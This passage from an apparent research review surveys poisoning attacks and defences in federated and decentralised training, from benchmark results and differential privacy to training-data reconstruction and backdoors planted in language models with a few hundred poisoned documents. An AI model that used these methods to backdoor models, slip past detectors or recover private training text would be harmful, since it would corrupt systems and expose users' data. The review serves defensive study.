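FLPoison, a benchmark by Zhang, Liu and colleagues, tests many of these rules under the same conditions. It covers 15 attacks and 17 defences on two image collections, CIFAR-10 and MNIST (handwritten digits that are easy for models to classify). Participants' data were either identically distributed or uneven. In half the runs, participants sent an update after a single training step (FedSGD), and in the other half they trained for longer between updates (FedAvg). This gives 2,040 combinations. Every participant took part in every round.

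Eight of the attacks tamper with updates to ruin the model as a whole. The other seven poison data, and sometimes the update too, to make the model give particular wrong answers, mostly through backdoors. The table shows averages over the attacks of each kind. A good defence has high accuracy in the first two columns and a low attack success rate in the last two.

| Rule | Accuracy under attacks on updates, MNIST (%) | Same, CIFAR-10 (%) | Success of data poisoning, MNIST (%) | Same, CIFAR-10 (%) |
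|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 62.4 | 57.2 | 76.7 | 57.9 |
| Norm clipping | 77.9 | 65.4 | 75.6 | 54.5 |
| Median | 72.5 | 68.8 | 42.4 | 54.5 |
| Trimmed mean | 59.1 | 61.8 | 69.2 | 62.2 |
| Krum | 58.4 | 60.2 | 29.1 | 9.0 |
| Multi-Krum | 57.2 | 64.6 | 32.5 | 8.6 |
| DnC | 83.3 | 69.8 | 53.2 | 17.6 |
| FLTrust | 92.0 | 72.0 | 18.8 | 46.3 |
| FLAME | 76.6 | 67.4 | 22.2 | 17.9 |
| CRFL | 68.9 | 51.4 | 76.0 | 63.4 |

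Zhang, Liu and colleagues rank FLTrust, DnC and FLAME among the best defences against both data poisoning and attacks on updates, but their own averages fully support this only for FLAME. FLTrust was the strongest against attacks on updates, but data poisoning still succeeded 46.3% of the time against it on CIFAR-10, and 53.2% of the time against DnC on MNIST. Krum and Multi-Krum stopped most data poisoning, but under attacks on updates they did slightly worse on MNIST than no defence at all. Norm clipping and CRFL, which were designed to stop backdoors, left the success rate of data poisoning almost unchanged or raised it. CRFL was tested on neural networks, which its certificate doesn't cover.

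Nearly all the defences were weaker when data were uneven, meaning that they differed between participants. With single-step updates on MNIST, FLAME's accuracy under attacks on updates was 94.4% with similar data and 55.0% with uneven data. When participants trained for longer, uneven data raised the success rate of data poisoning against FLAME from 6.3% to 40.3%. Only FLTrust kept an average accuracy of about 80% under attacks on updates with uneven data, and the next best rules averaged about 66%. Zhang, Liu and colleagues conclude that almost no robust defence exists for uneven data, which is the normal case in federated learning. Karimireddy, He and Jaggi designed bucketing for uneven data, shuffling updates into small groups before combining them, but it averaged 38.5% on MNIST under attacks on updates, the lowest accuracy of any defence.

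Adding attackers weakened some rules more than others. Further tests on MNIST raised the number of attackers from 5 to 24 out of 50 participants. Under attacks on updates, Krum lost about 35 points of accuracy and FLAME about 20, while FLTrust and DnC lost about one. Under data poisoning, FLAME lost the least accuracy, and FLTrust and DnC lost the most.

### Why published results often look better than this

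Papers that introduce a defence usually report much stronger results. Khan, Shejwalkar and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding FL Defenses*, examined how 50 such papers ran their tests and identified six common weaknesses:

| Weakness in the tests | How common it was |
|---|---|
| Data that are too easy | About 30% relied on MNIST |
| Identically distributed data | About 50% |
| A slow training method (FedSGD) | About 40% |
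| No test at the scale of phones | Only 24% used a cross-device setting |
| Simple attacks | About 40% |
| Overall accuracy only | Only 4% gave results for individual participants |

According to the abstract, about 30% of the papers used only MNIST. The main text gives 30% as MNIST's overall share, so the proportion that used no other dataset may be lower.

Khan and colleagues then showed how much these choices matter by testing the trimmed mean with 20% of participants malicious. With FedAvg on MNIST, an attack lowered accuracy by less than one point, so almost any defence would look good. On CIFAR-10, the drop reached 50%. They also varied how unevenly they divided Fashion-MNIST, a collection of clothing pictures. As the data became more uneven, accuracy fell only from 88% to 86% without an attack, but from 80% to 59% under attack. A stronger attack lowered it to 51%.

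Results also depend on how researchers divide the data among participants. One popular method sorts participants into groups and gives everyone in a group similar data. Honest updates then form tight clusters, so a bad update stands out more than it would in a real federation. Under the same attack, the trimmed mean kept 75% accuracy with the most uneven division of this kind, 16 points more than with the other method.

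FLDetector predicts each participant's next update from earlier ones and removes participants who deviate. It also did well only on easy data, identifying every attacker on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST but none on FEMNIST, where each participant's data are one real person's handwriting. Khan and colleagues also designed an attack that keeps malicious updates close to FLDetector's predictions, and at least some of the attackers escaped detection in every set-up but one.

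Weak attacks and easy data make a defence seem more effective than it is, but slow training and small federations exaggerate the need for one. Slow training gives attackers more rounds in which to do damage. On MNIST, an attack reduced accuracy from 96% to 81% when the model was trained with FedSGD for 2,000 rounds, but only from 98% to 96% with FedAvg, which needed 50 rounds. Small federations make it easy for researchers to assume a large share of attackers, which would be expensive to arrange among millions of phones.

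Without individual results, readers can't see the harm described earlier. If a rule shuts out one hospital in twenty, overall accuracy may fall by only a point or two while the model becomes useless for that hospital's patients. FLPoison also lacks individual results, and half of its runs use MNIST. Most of its attacks are not tailored to the defence they face, so a determined attacker might do better than its averages suggest.

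### A defence from 2026

EnCAgg, introduced by Zhang, Yang and colleagues in 2026, has some of the best reported results so far on CIFAR-10. The server must know in advance which participants are honest for at least two of them. It reduces each update to the two dimensions along which updates vary most, then groups updates that lie close together, using the distance between the known honest updates to decide how close is close enough. It keeps the group that contains the known honest updates or lies nearest to them. Because honest updates can be scattered, a small neural network then generates artificial points around the edge of this group, and the server repeats the grouping so that outlying honest updates can connect to it. The server discards the artificial points before averaging the real updates.

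With 60% of participants malicious, EnCAgg kept its accuracy on CIFAR-10 between 80.4% and 81.5% under three attacks, compared with 81.6% when nobody attacked. Krum, the median and the trimmed mean all fell below 18%, as expected when honest participants are in the minority. FLTrust kept 79.4% accuracy under one attack but dropped to about 20% under the other two. EnCAgg can work without an honest majority because the known participants give it the kind of outside information that FLTrust gets from clean data.

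These tests are better than most by Khan and colleagues' standards, because they include news recommendation as well as images, and attacks that imitate honest updates. Zhang, Yang and colleagues also tried an attack designed to beat EnCAgg by hiding its changes in the dimensions that the grouping leaves out. They report that accuracy was still 94.7% with 60% of participants malicious, but they don't name the data set. That accuracy would be far less impressive on MNIST than on CIFAR-10.

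The experiments were also limited to federations of only 20 or 50 participants, who sent an update after every batch, the slow method that Khan and colleagues criticise. The paper doesn't specify how unevenly the image data were divided, gives no results for individual participants and doesn't measure the success of backdoors. EnCAgg removes any grouped update that is too far from all the known honest participants. If those participants are two large city hospitals, a rural clinic with very different patients could lose its influence on the model, and the reported accuracy wouldn't show this.

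## Can a harmful update be found when the server may not look at it?

Nearly all the defences in the previous section require the server to read each participant's update. Many federations don't allow this, because an update can reveal the data it was computed from.

### What an update gives away

Shrikanth, Dambalkar and colleagues (2026), in *Stealing Exact Training Data from Other Clients during Federated Learning*, showed that even an ordinary participant can recover other participants' sentences. The attacker follows the protocol and uses only the shared models it receives:

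1. It works out the average update from two successive shared models and removes its own contribution.
2. It finds out which words the others trained on. In many language models, each word has its own set of input weights, which change only if the word occurs in the training text.
3. It builds candidate sentences from these words, using the rest of the update and the model's own estimate of which words follow which.
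4. It computes the update that each candidate would have caused, and keeps the sentence if the average contains that update.
5. It subtracts the contribution of the sentences it has found and searches the remainder again.

In one test, four other participants each trained a small language model on 32 sentences from film reviews. The attacker recovered 100 of the 128 sentences word for word, 51 in the first pass and 49 after subtracting, and accepted no false ones. In another test, the attacker recovered all of 32 short email passages. With 512 very short review sentences, the attacker recovered only 41–43%, whether the sentences came from 4 participants or 64, and the share fell towards zero as the amount of text in a round grew. With the longest email passages, a third of the accepted sentences were wrong, although the abstract claims 100% precision. The full attack works only on one family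 of language models.

Images can leak too. *Cascading Gradient Inversion via LT-Code Inspired Peeling in Federated Learning* (Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi, 2026) reports that an attacker who only observes honest training can recover 94–100% of the photographs in batches of up to 128. The attack applies when participants send an update after a single training step.

### How masks hide the updates

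An individual update is easier to attack than an average, because nobody else's data obscure it. Secure aggregation therefore lets the server learn only the sum. In the most common design, every pair of participants agrees on a secret random number, the mask, for each weight. One of the two adds it and the other subtracts it. Participant i, whose value is xᵢ, sends

yᵢ = xᵢ + Σ(j > i) mᵢⱼ − Σ(j < i) mⱼᵢ (mod q)

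Here mᵢⱼ is the mask that participants i and j share. "Mod q" means that numbers wrap around at q, as hours do on a clock, which makes every masked value equally likely whatever xᵢ is.

Suppose q is 100 and participants A, B and C hold the values 4, 7 and 2. A and B share the mask 31, A and C share 58, and B and C share 90.

| Participant | Calculation | Value sent |
|---|---|---|
| A | 4 + 31 + 58 | 93 |
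| B | 7 − 31 + 90 | 66 |
| C | 2 − 58 − 90 = −146 | 54 |

The three sent values add up to 213, which wraps around to 13, the sum of 4, 7 and 2. The masks cancel, so the server learns only this total. If B gave the server its masks, the server could work out that A and C together hold 6, but not how much each holds. If a participant drops out, its masks no longer cancel, so real protocols let the others reconstruct the missing masks.

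Secure aggregation hides individual updates from the server, but everyone still receives the combined result. Shrikanth and colleagues' attack needs only that result. *SRATTA* (2023) describes an attack on federations of organisations that recovers training examples from aggregated models and works out which ones came from the same participant. The finished model can also leak training data. In *Can Federated Learning Safeguard Private Data in LLM Training?*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025) extracted training text from shared language models by having them generate text, and larger models leaked more.

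The masks also hide attacks. If B had sent a poisoned value of 57 instead of 7, the server would have received a sum of 63 with no sign of who had raised it. The server can't compute Krum's distances, sort values for the median or the trimmed mean, compare directions for FLTrust, group updates for FLAME or EnCAgg, or clip an update that is too long. CRFL still works because it clips the shared model instead. In principle, participants and server could compute the other rules jointly under encryption, but in *RoFL*, Lycklama, Burkhalter and colleagues (2021) judge the overhead too high to be practical.

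### Proving that an update is small

A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. In RoFL, each participant proves that its hidden update is no larger than a limit set by the server. The participant first sends a commitment to each value in the update, which hides the value and prevents the participant from changing it later. It then proves either that every value lies within a fixed range or that the squares of the values add up to less than B², where B is the limit on the update's norm.

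The proof about squares isn't enough, because numbers wrap around at q. With q = 100, a value of 10 has the square 100, which wraps to 0, so a large update would appear to have zero length. Participants therefore also prove that each value is small. The server separately checks that the masks cancel, since a dishonest participant could otherwise corrupt the sum by using the wrong masks.

For an update of 262,000 values, the proof took about 155 seconds on a powerful machine and about 500 on a weak one. The server can reduce this time by checking only a random selection of values after the participants have committed to them. If at least 0.5% of an attacker's values break the limit, checking about 3,700 will miss them all only once in 100 million attempts. But this assumes an attacker has to change many values. In *ACORN*, Bell, Gascón and colleagues (2023) reject spot checks in a similar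 system because a large change to one or a few values can corrupt a model. Lycklama and colleagues accept the possibility but think such an attack would have to be extremely sophisticated.

Bell and colleagues compare how much data each participant has to send in a federation of 1,000, with 262,144 values per update:

| System | Data sent per participant | Can finish the round if someone cheats |
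|---|---|---|
| No protection | 705 KB | – |
| Secure aggregation without proofs | 1,030 KB | No |
| RoFL | More than 51 MB | No |
| EIFFeL | 240 GB (extrapolated) | Yes |
| ACORN-detect | 1,032 KB | No |
| ACORN-robust | 1,350 KB | Yes |

ACORN is so much more efficient because a participant commits to the whole update at once instead of to each value. With ACORN-detect, one cheating participant can stop the round. ACORN-robust removes the cheater's update and continues, but the server and participants must exchange messages more often. Ma, Karthikeyan and colleagues (2025) report in *Armadillo* that this takes 9 to 13 exchanges for 1,000 participants. Their own system takes three exchanges but requires about 1.6 times as much computation by each participant.

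EIFFeL (Roy Chowdhury, Guo and colleagues, 2021) is designed to enforce any public test that a program can carry out on one update with additions and multiplications, but it needs a great deal of computation. The test could compare an update with a public reference, but it could not be Krum, which compares participants' updates with each other. Participants verify one another's proofs, and the design requires that fewer than a third of them be malicious. A round took about 2.4 seconds with 100 participants and updates of only 1,000 values, and the computation grows with the square of the number of participants.

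### Why a small update can still do harm

A proof of an update's size does not reveal anything about the data behind it. Lycklama and colleagues tested a size limit of 1.5 times the median size of participants' updates. One attacker took part in every round, alongside 29 honest participants in the handwritten-digit tests and 39 in the CIFAR-10 tests.

The limit worked well against backdoors on common inputs, such as green cars. Model replacement, Neurotoxin and Wen and colleagues' attack all failed, although the last two had survived size caps in earlier experiments. Those two attacks succeeded again when the limit was too loose, but setting it too tight slowed honest training.

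The defence did not stop backdoors on rare inputs. The attacker reached 50% accuracy on unusual sevens after 75 rounds and on Southwest Airlines planes after 500. Adding a pixel pattern to common images made them rare enough for the attack to work on them too. Lycklama and colleagues attribute this to how models learn, since a model has to memorise rare examples to handle them correctly and will memorise an attacker's examples in the same way. An attacker who follows the training procedure on bad data can therefore supply a valid proof. They consider this less of a danger among phones, where an attacker would need to control more than 1% of the devices to take part often enough.

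### Limiting influence with noise

Differential privacy limits how much anyone can learn about a participant from the shared model. Because it does so by limiting the participant's effect on the model, it also restrains attackers. In each round, the server clips every update Δᵢ to a norm of at most C, adds random noise to the sum, and divides by the number of participants m:

w′ = w + (1/m) · (Σᵢ clip(Δᵢ) + noise)

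The guarantee compares training with and without one participant. For any set S of possible models,

P(model in S, with the participant) ≤ e^ε · P(model in S, without the participant) + δ

A smaller ε means stronger privacy, and δ is the small probability that the guarantee fails. The guarantee covers all of training, however often the participant takes part.

Let S be the set of models that label a certain striped car as a bird. If training without the attacker would produce a model in S 1% of the time, and ε is 1, the attacker can raise this to at most about 2.7%. This holds for any trigger, including rare ones. But the limit weakens quickly as ε or the number of attackers grows. With three attackers and ε = 1, it is about 20%. With one attacker and ε = 5, the formula gives 148%, which sets no limit because a probability can't exceed 100%.

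The noise must be large enough to hide one participant, so it distorts the average much less in a large federation. Suppose C is 1.5, the model has 262,144 weights, and the noise added to each weight's sum has a standard deviation of 1.5. With 100 participants, the noise in the average has a norm of about 7.7, although the average update's norm can't exceed 1.5. With 10,000 participants, the noise's norm falls to about 0.08.

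Published results follow this pattern. In *Learning Differentially Private Recurrent Language Models*, McMahan, Ramage and colleagues (2018) used differential privacy to train a word predictor on data from hundreds of thousands of users, with a negligible loss of accuracy. Bagdasaryan and colleagues worked with smaller federations and found that participant-level differential privacy weakened backdoors but also reduced accuracy on the ordinary task. In *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?*, Sun, Kairouz and colleagues (2019) stopped attacks with little loss of accuracy by adding less noise, but the noise was too weak to give a meaningful privacy guarantee.

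The loss of accuracy is also uneven. In *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy* (2019), Bagdasaryan, Poursaeed and Shmatikov found that accuracy fell most for groups with little data. Noise makes rare examples harder to memorise, whether they come from an attacker or from a hospital with unusual patients.

With secure aggregation, the server can't clip updates, so participants have to clip their own, and an attacker would not do so. Differential privacy therefore works as a defence only if participants prove that their updates are within the size limit. It also protects against leaks that secure aggregation doesn't prevent. When Shrikanth and colleagues added noise to the updates, their attack no longer recovered any sentence exactly. Clipping alone made no difference.

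### Testing the shared model instead

The server can also leave the updates hidden and examine their result. In *BaFFLe* (Andreina, Marson and colleagues, 2020), participants test each new shared model on their own data:

1. The server sends the new model and a series of recently accepted ones to ten randomly chosen participants.
2. Each participant measures how the error rate for every class changed from one model to the next.
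3. It votes to reject the new model if the latest change is unusual compared with the earlier ones.
4. If enough participants vote to reject, five in the standard set-up, the server discards the new model and returns to the previous one.

Andreina and colleagues tested this against model replacement by a single attacker, where none of the participants checking the models held triggered images. When participants looked back over 20 rounds, they caught every attack on CIFAR-10 and rejected 2–3% of clean models, and they made no mistakes on handwritten characters. With only 10 rounds, they missed every attack on the characters. With 30, they missed 20–60% of the attacks on CIFAR-10, depending on how much data they held.

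Each perfect score rests on at most 15 poisoned updates, too few to rule out a true miss rate of 10%. In the test on characters, the attacker made the model misread an entire class, which any participant with examples of that class would notice. A backdoor on rare inputs might not change the ordinary error rates at all, and a slow attack might change them too little in any one round to be noticed. Andreina and colleagues did test an attacker who trained its model to pass the same check on its own data. Because the attacker didn't know what data the others had, participants still caught nearly all of these attacks, missing 11% in the worst case.

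BaFFLe works only if most testers are honest. Since some honest participants also misjudge the model, Andreina and colleagues estimate that BaFFLe can tolerate about three malicious testers in ten. Rejecting a model also discards the whole round's work without identifying the attacker. If the same few organisations take part in every round, a persistent attacker could cause repeated rejections and stop training altogether.

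The procedure may also make leaks worse. Each tester downloads about 20 earlier models, or 200 MB in the experiments. The differences between successive models are average updates, which Shrikanth and colleagues' attack uses. They include updates from rounds in which the tester took no part.

### Tracing and removing an attacker afterwards

If a backdoor is found after training, the server may still be able to identify who planted it. FLForensics, which Jia and colleagues proposed in 2024, starts from an input the model misclassified. The server uses stored models and updates to estimate how far each participant's contributions moved the model towards the wrong answer. Participants with many honest examples of the predicted class also score highly, so the server also compares their scores on an ordinary input of that class.

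Excluding the attacker from future rounds leaves the backdoor in the model, which may take many rounds to fade. Federated unlearning aims to remove a participant's past influence. The surest method is to retrain from scratch without that participant, but everyone else then has to repeat their training.

FedRecover, by Cao and colleagues (2022), reduces that work. The server restarts from the original model and estimates what each remaining participant would have sent:

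estimated update = stored update + H · (new model − old model)

H approximates how that participant's update changes when the model changes, and the server calculates it from the stored history. To stop errors from building up, participants compute real updates in some rounds.

Wu, Zhu and Mitra described a quicker method in *Federated Unlearning with Knowledge Distillation* (2022). The server subtracts all of the attacker's past contributions from the finished model. This damages the model, because honest participants computed their later updates on top of those contributions. The server then repairs it by training it to imitate the old model's answers on clean, unlabelled data. These data contain no triggers, so the repair should not restore the backdoor, and in the paper's experiments the backdoor almost disappeared.

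Removing a participant can remove its backdoor if the server has identified every attacker. If four participants planted the same backdoor and the server removes one, the other three contributions remain. Some unlearning methods also require the departing participant to undo its own training, which is reasonable to expect of a hospital withdrawing its data but not of an attacker.

FLForensics, FedRecover and the subtraction method all need a record of individual updates, and secure aggregation prevents the server from keeping one. For 50 participants, 1,000 rounds and 262,144 weights, the record would be only about 50 GB. Privacy is the bigger problem, because anyone who obtained the record could try to reconstruct the training data from it.

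### What each answer demands

| Answer | From the server | From participants | Effect on their privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proofs of size | A well-chosen limit and a check of every proof | Extra computation and data in each round | Updates stay hidden, though RoFL's median-based limit requires participants to report their size |
| Differential privacy | Noise, and enough participants to absorb it | Proofs that they clipped their updates, and some loss of accuracy | Improves, and covers the shared model too |
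| BaFFLe | A store of past models and a voting threshold | Labelled data, testing and large downloads | Updates stay hidden, but testers receive more models to analyse |
| Tracing and removal | A store of every individual update | Trust in the server, and sometimes retraining | Secure aggregation is no longer possible |

Combining proofs with noise works best for phones, because each round can include so many of them that the noise has little effect on accuracy. With only a handful of hospitals, the noise would reduce accuracy too much, so they may prefer to let a server they trust store their updates so that it can trace an attack later.

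## How large is the threat to systems in use?

The best documented federated system in everyday use is Gboard, Google's keyboard for Android. In 2021, Shejwalkar and colleagues put its installations at about one billion. They also named Apple, which used federated learning for speech recognition in Siri, and the Chinese online bank WeBank, which used it to predict credit risk. In 2024, Daly and colleagues cited production systems at Google, Apple and Meta. Google's systems suggested words and emoji in the keyboard, proposed replies in Android Messages and helped people select text on their phones.

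Neither paper describes a case in which someone poisoned one of these systems, but that is weak evidence that nobody has. Under secure aggregation, the operator never sees any individual participant's update. Shejwalkar and colleagues point out that an operator whose model reaches about 80% accuracy can't tell that it would have reached 85% without an attack. A backdoor is even harder to notice because it leaves ordinary accuracy unchanged, and a company that found one would have little reason to announce it. The lack of reported cases is evidence against crude, large-scale attacks, since many people would notice if their keyboard began suggesting nonsense.

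### How Gboard trains its models now

According to Shejwalkar and colleagues, deployed federated systems in 2021 used only plain averaging to combine updates. Xu and Zhang (2025) report in *Synthetic and federated* that all of Gboard's language models trained on user data now use federated learning with differential privacy, and that Google has replaced every older model that lacked it. They present this as a privacy measure, but differential privacy also caps the size of updates and adds noise, which should restrain attackers too.

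The formal guarantee varies greatly in strength. Daly and colleagues report values of ε between 0.994 and 13.69 for more than thirty Gboard models. The lowest value, close to the ε of 1 in the earlier example, tightly limits what one attacker can achieve. At the highest value, the multiplier e^ε is about 880,000, so the guarantee doesn't rule out one participant turning a one-in-a-million outcome into a likely one. A single capped update among thousands will almost certainly have a far smaller effect.

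The cap must also be one that an attacker can't bypass. *Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy* (2023) describes a system that combines differential privacy with secure aggregation. This combination leaves the phones to clip their own updates, so an attacker running altered software could skip that step. Daly and colleagues think that verifying which code a phone is running is possible but difficult.

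Gboard also looks for new words that people type, and it no longer relies on phones to do this analysis. Google Research's *Discovering new words with confidential federated analytics* reports that the analysis runs inside sealed server hardware, as in Google's newer training system. The new method covers more than 900 languages, according to InfoQ (2025). A dishonest user could still upload made-up words.

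### The case that poisoning is a minor threat

Shejwalkar and colleagues argue that researchers who study poisoning assume far too many attackers. In the strongest attacks they review, up to 25% of participants are malicious, which for Gboard would mean 250 million phones. They price a cheap phone at about $25, so the hardware alone would cost $6.25 billion. An attacker could take over other people's phones instead, but would have to evade malware scanners and keep up with every change to the app. Someone with that much access could make money more directly, for example by stealing passwords or committing bank fraud.

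They put the realistic maximum at 0.1% of participants for data poisoning and 0.01% for model poisoning, which requires breaking into the phone's software. For Gboard, that is still a million phones and 100,000 phones. They then simulated untargeted attacks at these rates on FEMNIST (handwritten characters), CIFAR-10 and Purchase, a collection of shopping records. Their introduction gives these accuracies for plain averaging:

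| Data | Participants in standard set-up | No attack (%) | 0.1% poison their data (%) | 0.01% poison the model (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEMNIST | 34,000 | 83.4 | 81.4 | 73.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 86.6 | 85.1 | 82.9 |
| Purchase | 5,000 | 85.4 | 85.3 | 76.4 |

The results section gives different figures for FEMNIST, with a loss of about 5 points from data poisoning and 2 points from model poisoning, starting from 82.3%. The two versions also differ on which attack does more damage. On CIFAR-10, 0.01% of 1,000 participants would be a tenth of one attacker, so it is unclear what that figure measures.

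Shejwalkar and colleagues' measure of damage probably also makes plain averaging look safer than it is. They compare the highest accuracy the model reaches with and without an attack, so the measure misses damage done after the model peaks. Their model-poisoning attacker multiplies its update by an enormous number, such as 10²⁰, and they note that the model learns nothing more once the server has selected one such participant. In the FEMNIST test, the server selects 50 participants in each of 500 rounds. If 0.01% of participants are attackers, the server selects an attacker only two or three times during training, the first time after about 200 rounds on average. By then, the model may already be close to its best accuracy. With the same share of attackers, a server that selects 1,000 phones per round would include one about once every ten rounds.

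The evidence that the threat is small is much stronger for systems with simple defences. With norm clipping, Multi-Krum or the trimmed mean, attacks at realistic rates reduced accuracy by at most one percentage point, and in most settings this held even when 1% of participants were attackers. After 5,000 rounds with 0.1% of participants poisoning the model, accuracy fell by less than 5% with clipping and didn't fall at all with the other two rules. Limiting how much data each participant can contribute also made data poisoning almost harmless on FEMNIST and CIFAR-10, without any special averaging rule.

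These results look far better than those in the FLPoison benchmark, where attacks on updates left CIFAR-10 accuracy at 65% when clipping was used. Much of the difference probably comes from how often attackers take part. Every participant in FLPoison joins every round, whereas with phones, most rounds include no attacker at realistic attacker rates. The sceptical result therefore applies to large federations that select participants at random, and is little reassurance for small ones.

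Shejwalkar and colleagues argue, mainly from the members' contracts, that neither outsiders nor members are likely to poison a model trained by a federation of organisations. An outsider would have to break into a bank or hospital with professionally maintained software and stay there for many rounds. A member that attacked the others would breach its contract and might face prosecution. They therefore test only bad data that customers or patients supply to the organisations. In a simulated federation of 50 organisations, this data had no effect, even with plain averaging.

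A contract can deter a member from attacking, but it doesn't prevent a software fault or a badly labelled archive. An employee may already have the access that an outsider would need to gain. The experiments didn't include an organisation that submits manipulated updates, so they don't measure how much damage one would do.

### Backdoors are a different problem

Shejwalkar and colleagues studied only untargeted attacks, arguing that these affect every user and can go unnoticed for a long time. They concede in an appendix that simple mislabelled data can insert a backdoor despite state-of-the-art defences. Their conclusion that federated learning is "highly robust in practice" therefore doesn't extend to backdoors. In Bagdasaryan and colleagues' test, eight attackers among 80,000 Reddit users planted backdoors. That is 0.01% of participants, the rate that Shejwalkar and colleagues consider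 realistic, although the server in that test didn't cap updates.

Two of the sceptical paper's four authors worked at Google, which runs one of the systems they judge to be safe. Working there gave those two knowledge of production systems that most academics lack, but Google also benefits from the conclusion. Outsiders can't repeat the tests on real keyboard data because the data are proprietary. They can check the simulations, but the limits of 0.1% and 0.01% rest largely on expert judgement about what attackers can afford.

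### Does a cap on updates stop backdoors?

A dispute between two other papers is more directly relevant to backdoors. In *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?*, Sun, Kairouz and colleagues (2019) trained a model to read digits handwritten by 3,383 people, 30 of whom took part in each round. The attackers wanted the model to read certain writers' sevens as ones. Honest participants could hold correctly labelled examples of the same sevens. Three of the four authors worked at Google, and the fourth was an intern there.

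The attack's success depended largely on the share of attackers, and it weakened when they made up less than 1% of participants. Clipping updates to a norm of 3 stopped it with almost no loss of ordinary accuracy, even when every round included one attacker who knew the limit and trained to stay within it. In most rounds, 90% of honest updates had a norm below 2, so the limit affected few of them. A limit of 5 was too loose to stop the attack, but adding a small amount of noise helped.

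Wang and colleagues replied in 2020 with a paper subtitled "Yes, You Really Can Backdoor Federated Learning". Their edge-case backdoors targeted rare inputs, such as images of Southwest Airlines planes. Attackers who struck once every ten rounds and kept their updates within a well-chosen limit got past clipping, weak noise, Krum, Multi-Krum and RFA. Krum sometimes made the attack stronger because it adopts a single update. When that update was the attacker's, it replaced the shared model without needing to be scaled up. Attackers who only poisoned their data still got past clipping and RFA, but Krum stopped them.

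Krum succeeded against data poisoning, but it also excluded honest participants. Wang and colleagues gave ten honest participants correctly labelled pictures of Southwest planes, and Krum never selected an update from any of them. Multi-Krum selected their updates only when several of the ten happened to take part in the same round. Adding more noise also stopped the backdoor, but it reduced accuracy on Southwest planes more than on other images.

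The two papers contradict each other less than their titles suggest, because they tested different backdoors. When Wang and colleagues gave honest participants half of the rare images, correctly labelled, the attack weakened but still worked fairly well. It weakened further when they gave them 90%. Lycklama and colleagues' later tests of size limits fit the same pattern, since common backdoors failed and rare ones succeeded.

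Clipping doesn't reliably stop common backdoors either. *Local and Central Differential Privacy for Robustness and Privacy in Federated Learning* (2020) repeated Sun and colleagues' experiment and extended it to text. On handwritten digits, a cap of 5 with a little noise reduced backdoor accuracy from about 88% to 16%. On Reddit comments, a cap of 10 left three backdoors at 60–70% accuracy. On tweets, a cap of 15 left backdoor accuracy at about 43%, or 35% with noise. The text results are more relevant to a keyboard.

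Stronger noise makes attacks on a large federation much harder. When Bagdasaryan and colleagues trained with differential privacy, the backdoor remained effective if attackers made up at least 5% of a round, or 50 of 1,000 participants. If phones are selected at random, an attacker would need to control 50 million of a billion phones to average that share. Attacks on common phrases in Gboard therefore seem out of reach for nearly everyone. A backdoor on a phrase that almost nobody types might need fewer phones, but neither side of the dispute tested such a backdoor against noise as strong as Gboard's.

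### Is a percentage the right measure?

These estimates all express an attacker's strength as a share of participants, which is the wrong measure for language models trained on web text. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) inserted 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data of models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Each document contained ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then gibberish, so that the model would learn to produce gibberish whenever the phrase appeared.

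The experiments covered 72 models in total. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the 13-billion-parameter one. The number of documents needed stayed nearly the same as models grew, whereas an attacker who needed a fixed percentage would have to write more for each larger model. Larger data sets also offer more places to hide the documents.

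Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an openly available chat model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. The attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even when the clean data grew from 1,000 to 100,000 examples.

Producing gibberish is a simple behaviour, however, and more complex backdoors may need more examples. In a related test, the trigger made a model switch from English to German, and further training on clean text slowly weakened the effect. Souly and colleagues didn't test whether backdoors from pretraining survive the safety training developers do before release.

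The figure of 250 poisoned documents doesn't apply directly to federated learning, because it describes one developer training on text that anyone can post on the web. Once the poisoned documents are in the data set, the model trains on all of them, however much other text there is. In a federation of phones, the server selects participants at random, so adding honest phones gives each attacker fewer turns. If 1,000 phones take part in each of 2,000 rounds, 250 attackers would get about 500 turns in total among a million phones, but most likely none among a billion.

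Averaging alone doesn't explain the difference, since ordinary training also averages over many examples at each step. But in federated averaging, a participant may take many training steps on poisoned examples, and those steps reach the shared model as a single update, whose size the server may cap. Souly and colleagues found that an attacker needed more poisoned examples in total when each batch contained more of them. They suspect that a model must take a certain number of successive training steps on poisoned data before it learns the backdoor. If the same is true in a federation, the number of rounds attackers join matters more than how much poisoned data each holds.

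In a federation of phones, a small share of attackers is reassuring only because it gives them few chances to send updates. But in a federation of twenty hospitals that all take part in every round, one attacker can send 500 updates in 500 rounds.

### When strangers train a language model together

Open decentralised training has neither large random pools nor contracts. People who don't know each other combine their computers over the internet to train a language model, usually contributing computing power rather than private data. In data parallelism, each participant holds a copy of the model and trains it on part of the data, much as in federated learning. In pipeline parallelism, each participant holds only some of the layers, called a stage, and passes the results to the holder of the next stage.

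Attackers have a different kind of influence in pipeline training, where several computers fine-tune a model together and each holds one stage of it. In *Backdoor Attacks on Decentralised Post-Training* (2026), the attacker holds a middle stage, so it sees neither the model's input text nor its output text. It first trains a backdoored copy of the model on its own, then uses this copy to introduce the backdoor into its stage gradually during the joint training. Because each stage has only one computer, there are no honest updates to dilute the attacker's, or for the median, Krum and similar rules to compare it with.

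Many systems assign several workers to each stage, which makes comparison possible again. *SENTINEL* (2026) introduces a way to verify workers' contributions stage by stage. In experiments that went beyond hundreds of workers, it detected and limited various attacks while training continued to converge. But those attacks were designed to disrupt training. A backdoor lets training proceed normally, so a check that catches disruption may miss it.

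Unsafe behaviour can also spread through reinforcement learning. *Hail to the Thief* (2025) studies a decentralised form of GRPO, in which a model writes several answers to the same question and learns from those that score better than the group's average. The paper proposes attacks that contributors could use to poison the model, along with defences. As of November 2025, its authors knew of a few test deployments but no active system that paid contributors. Payment would attract more strangers, including some who only want to be paid, so unpaid tests may be a poor guide to how paid contributors would behave.

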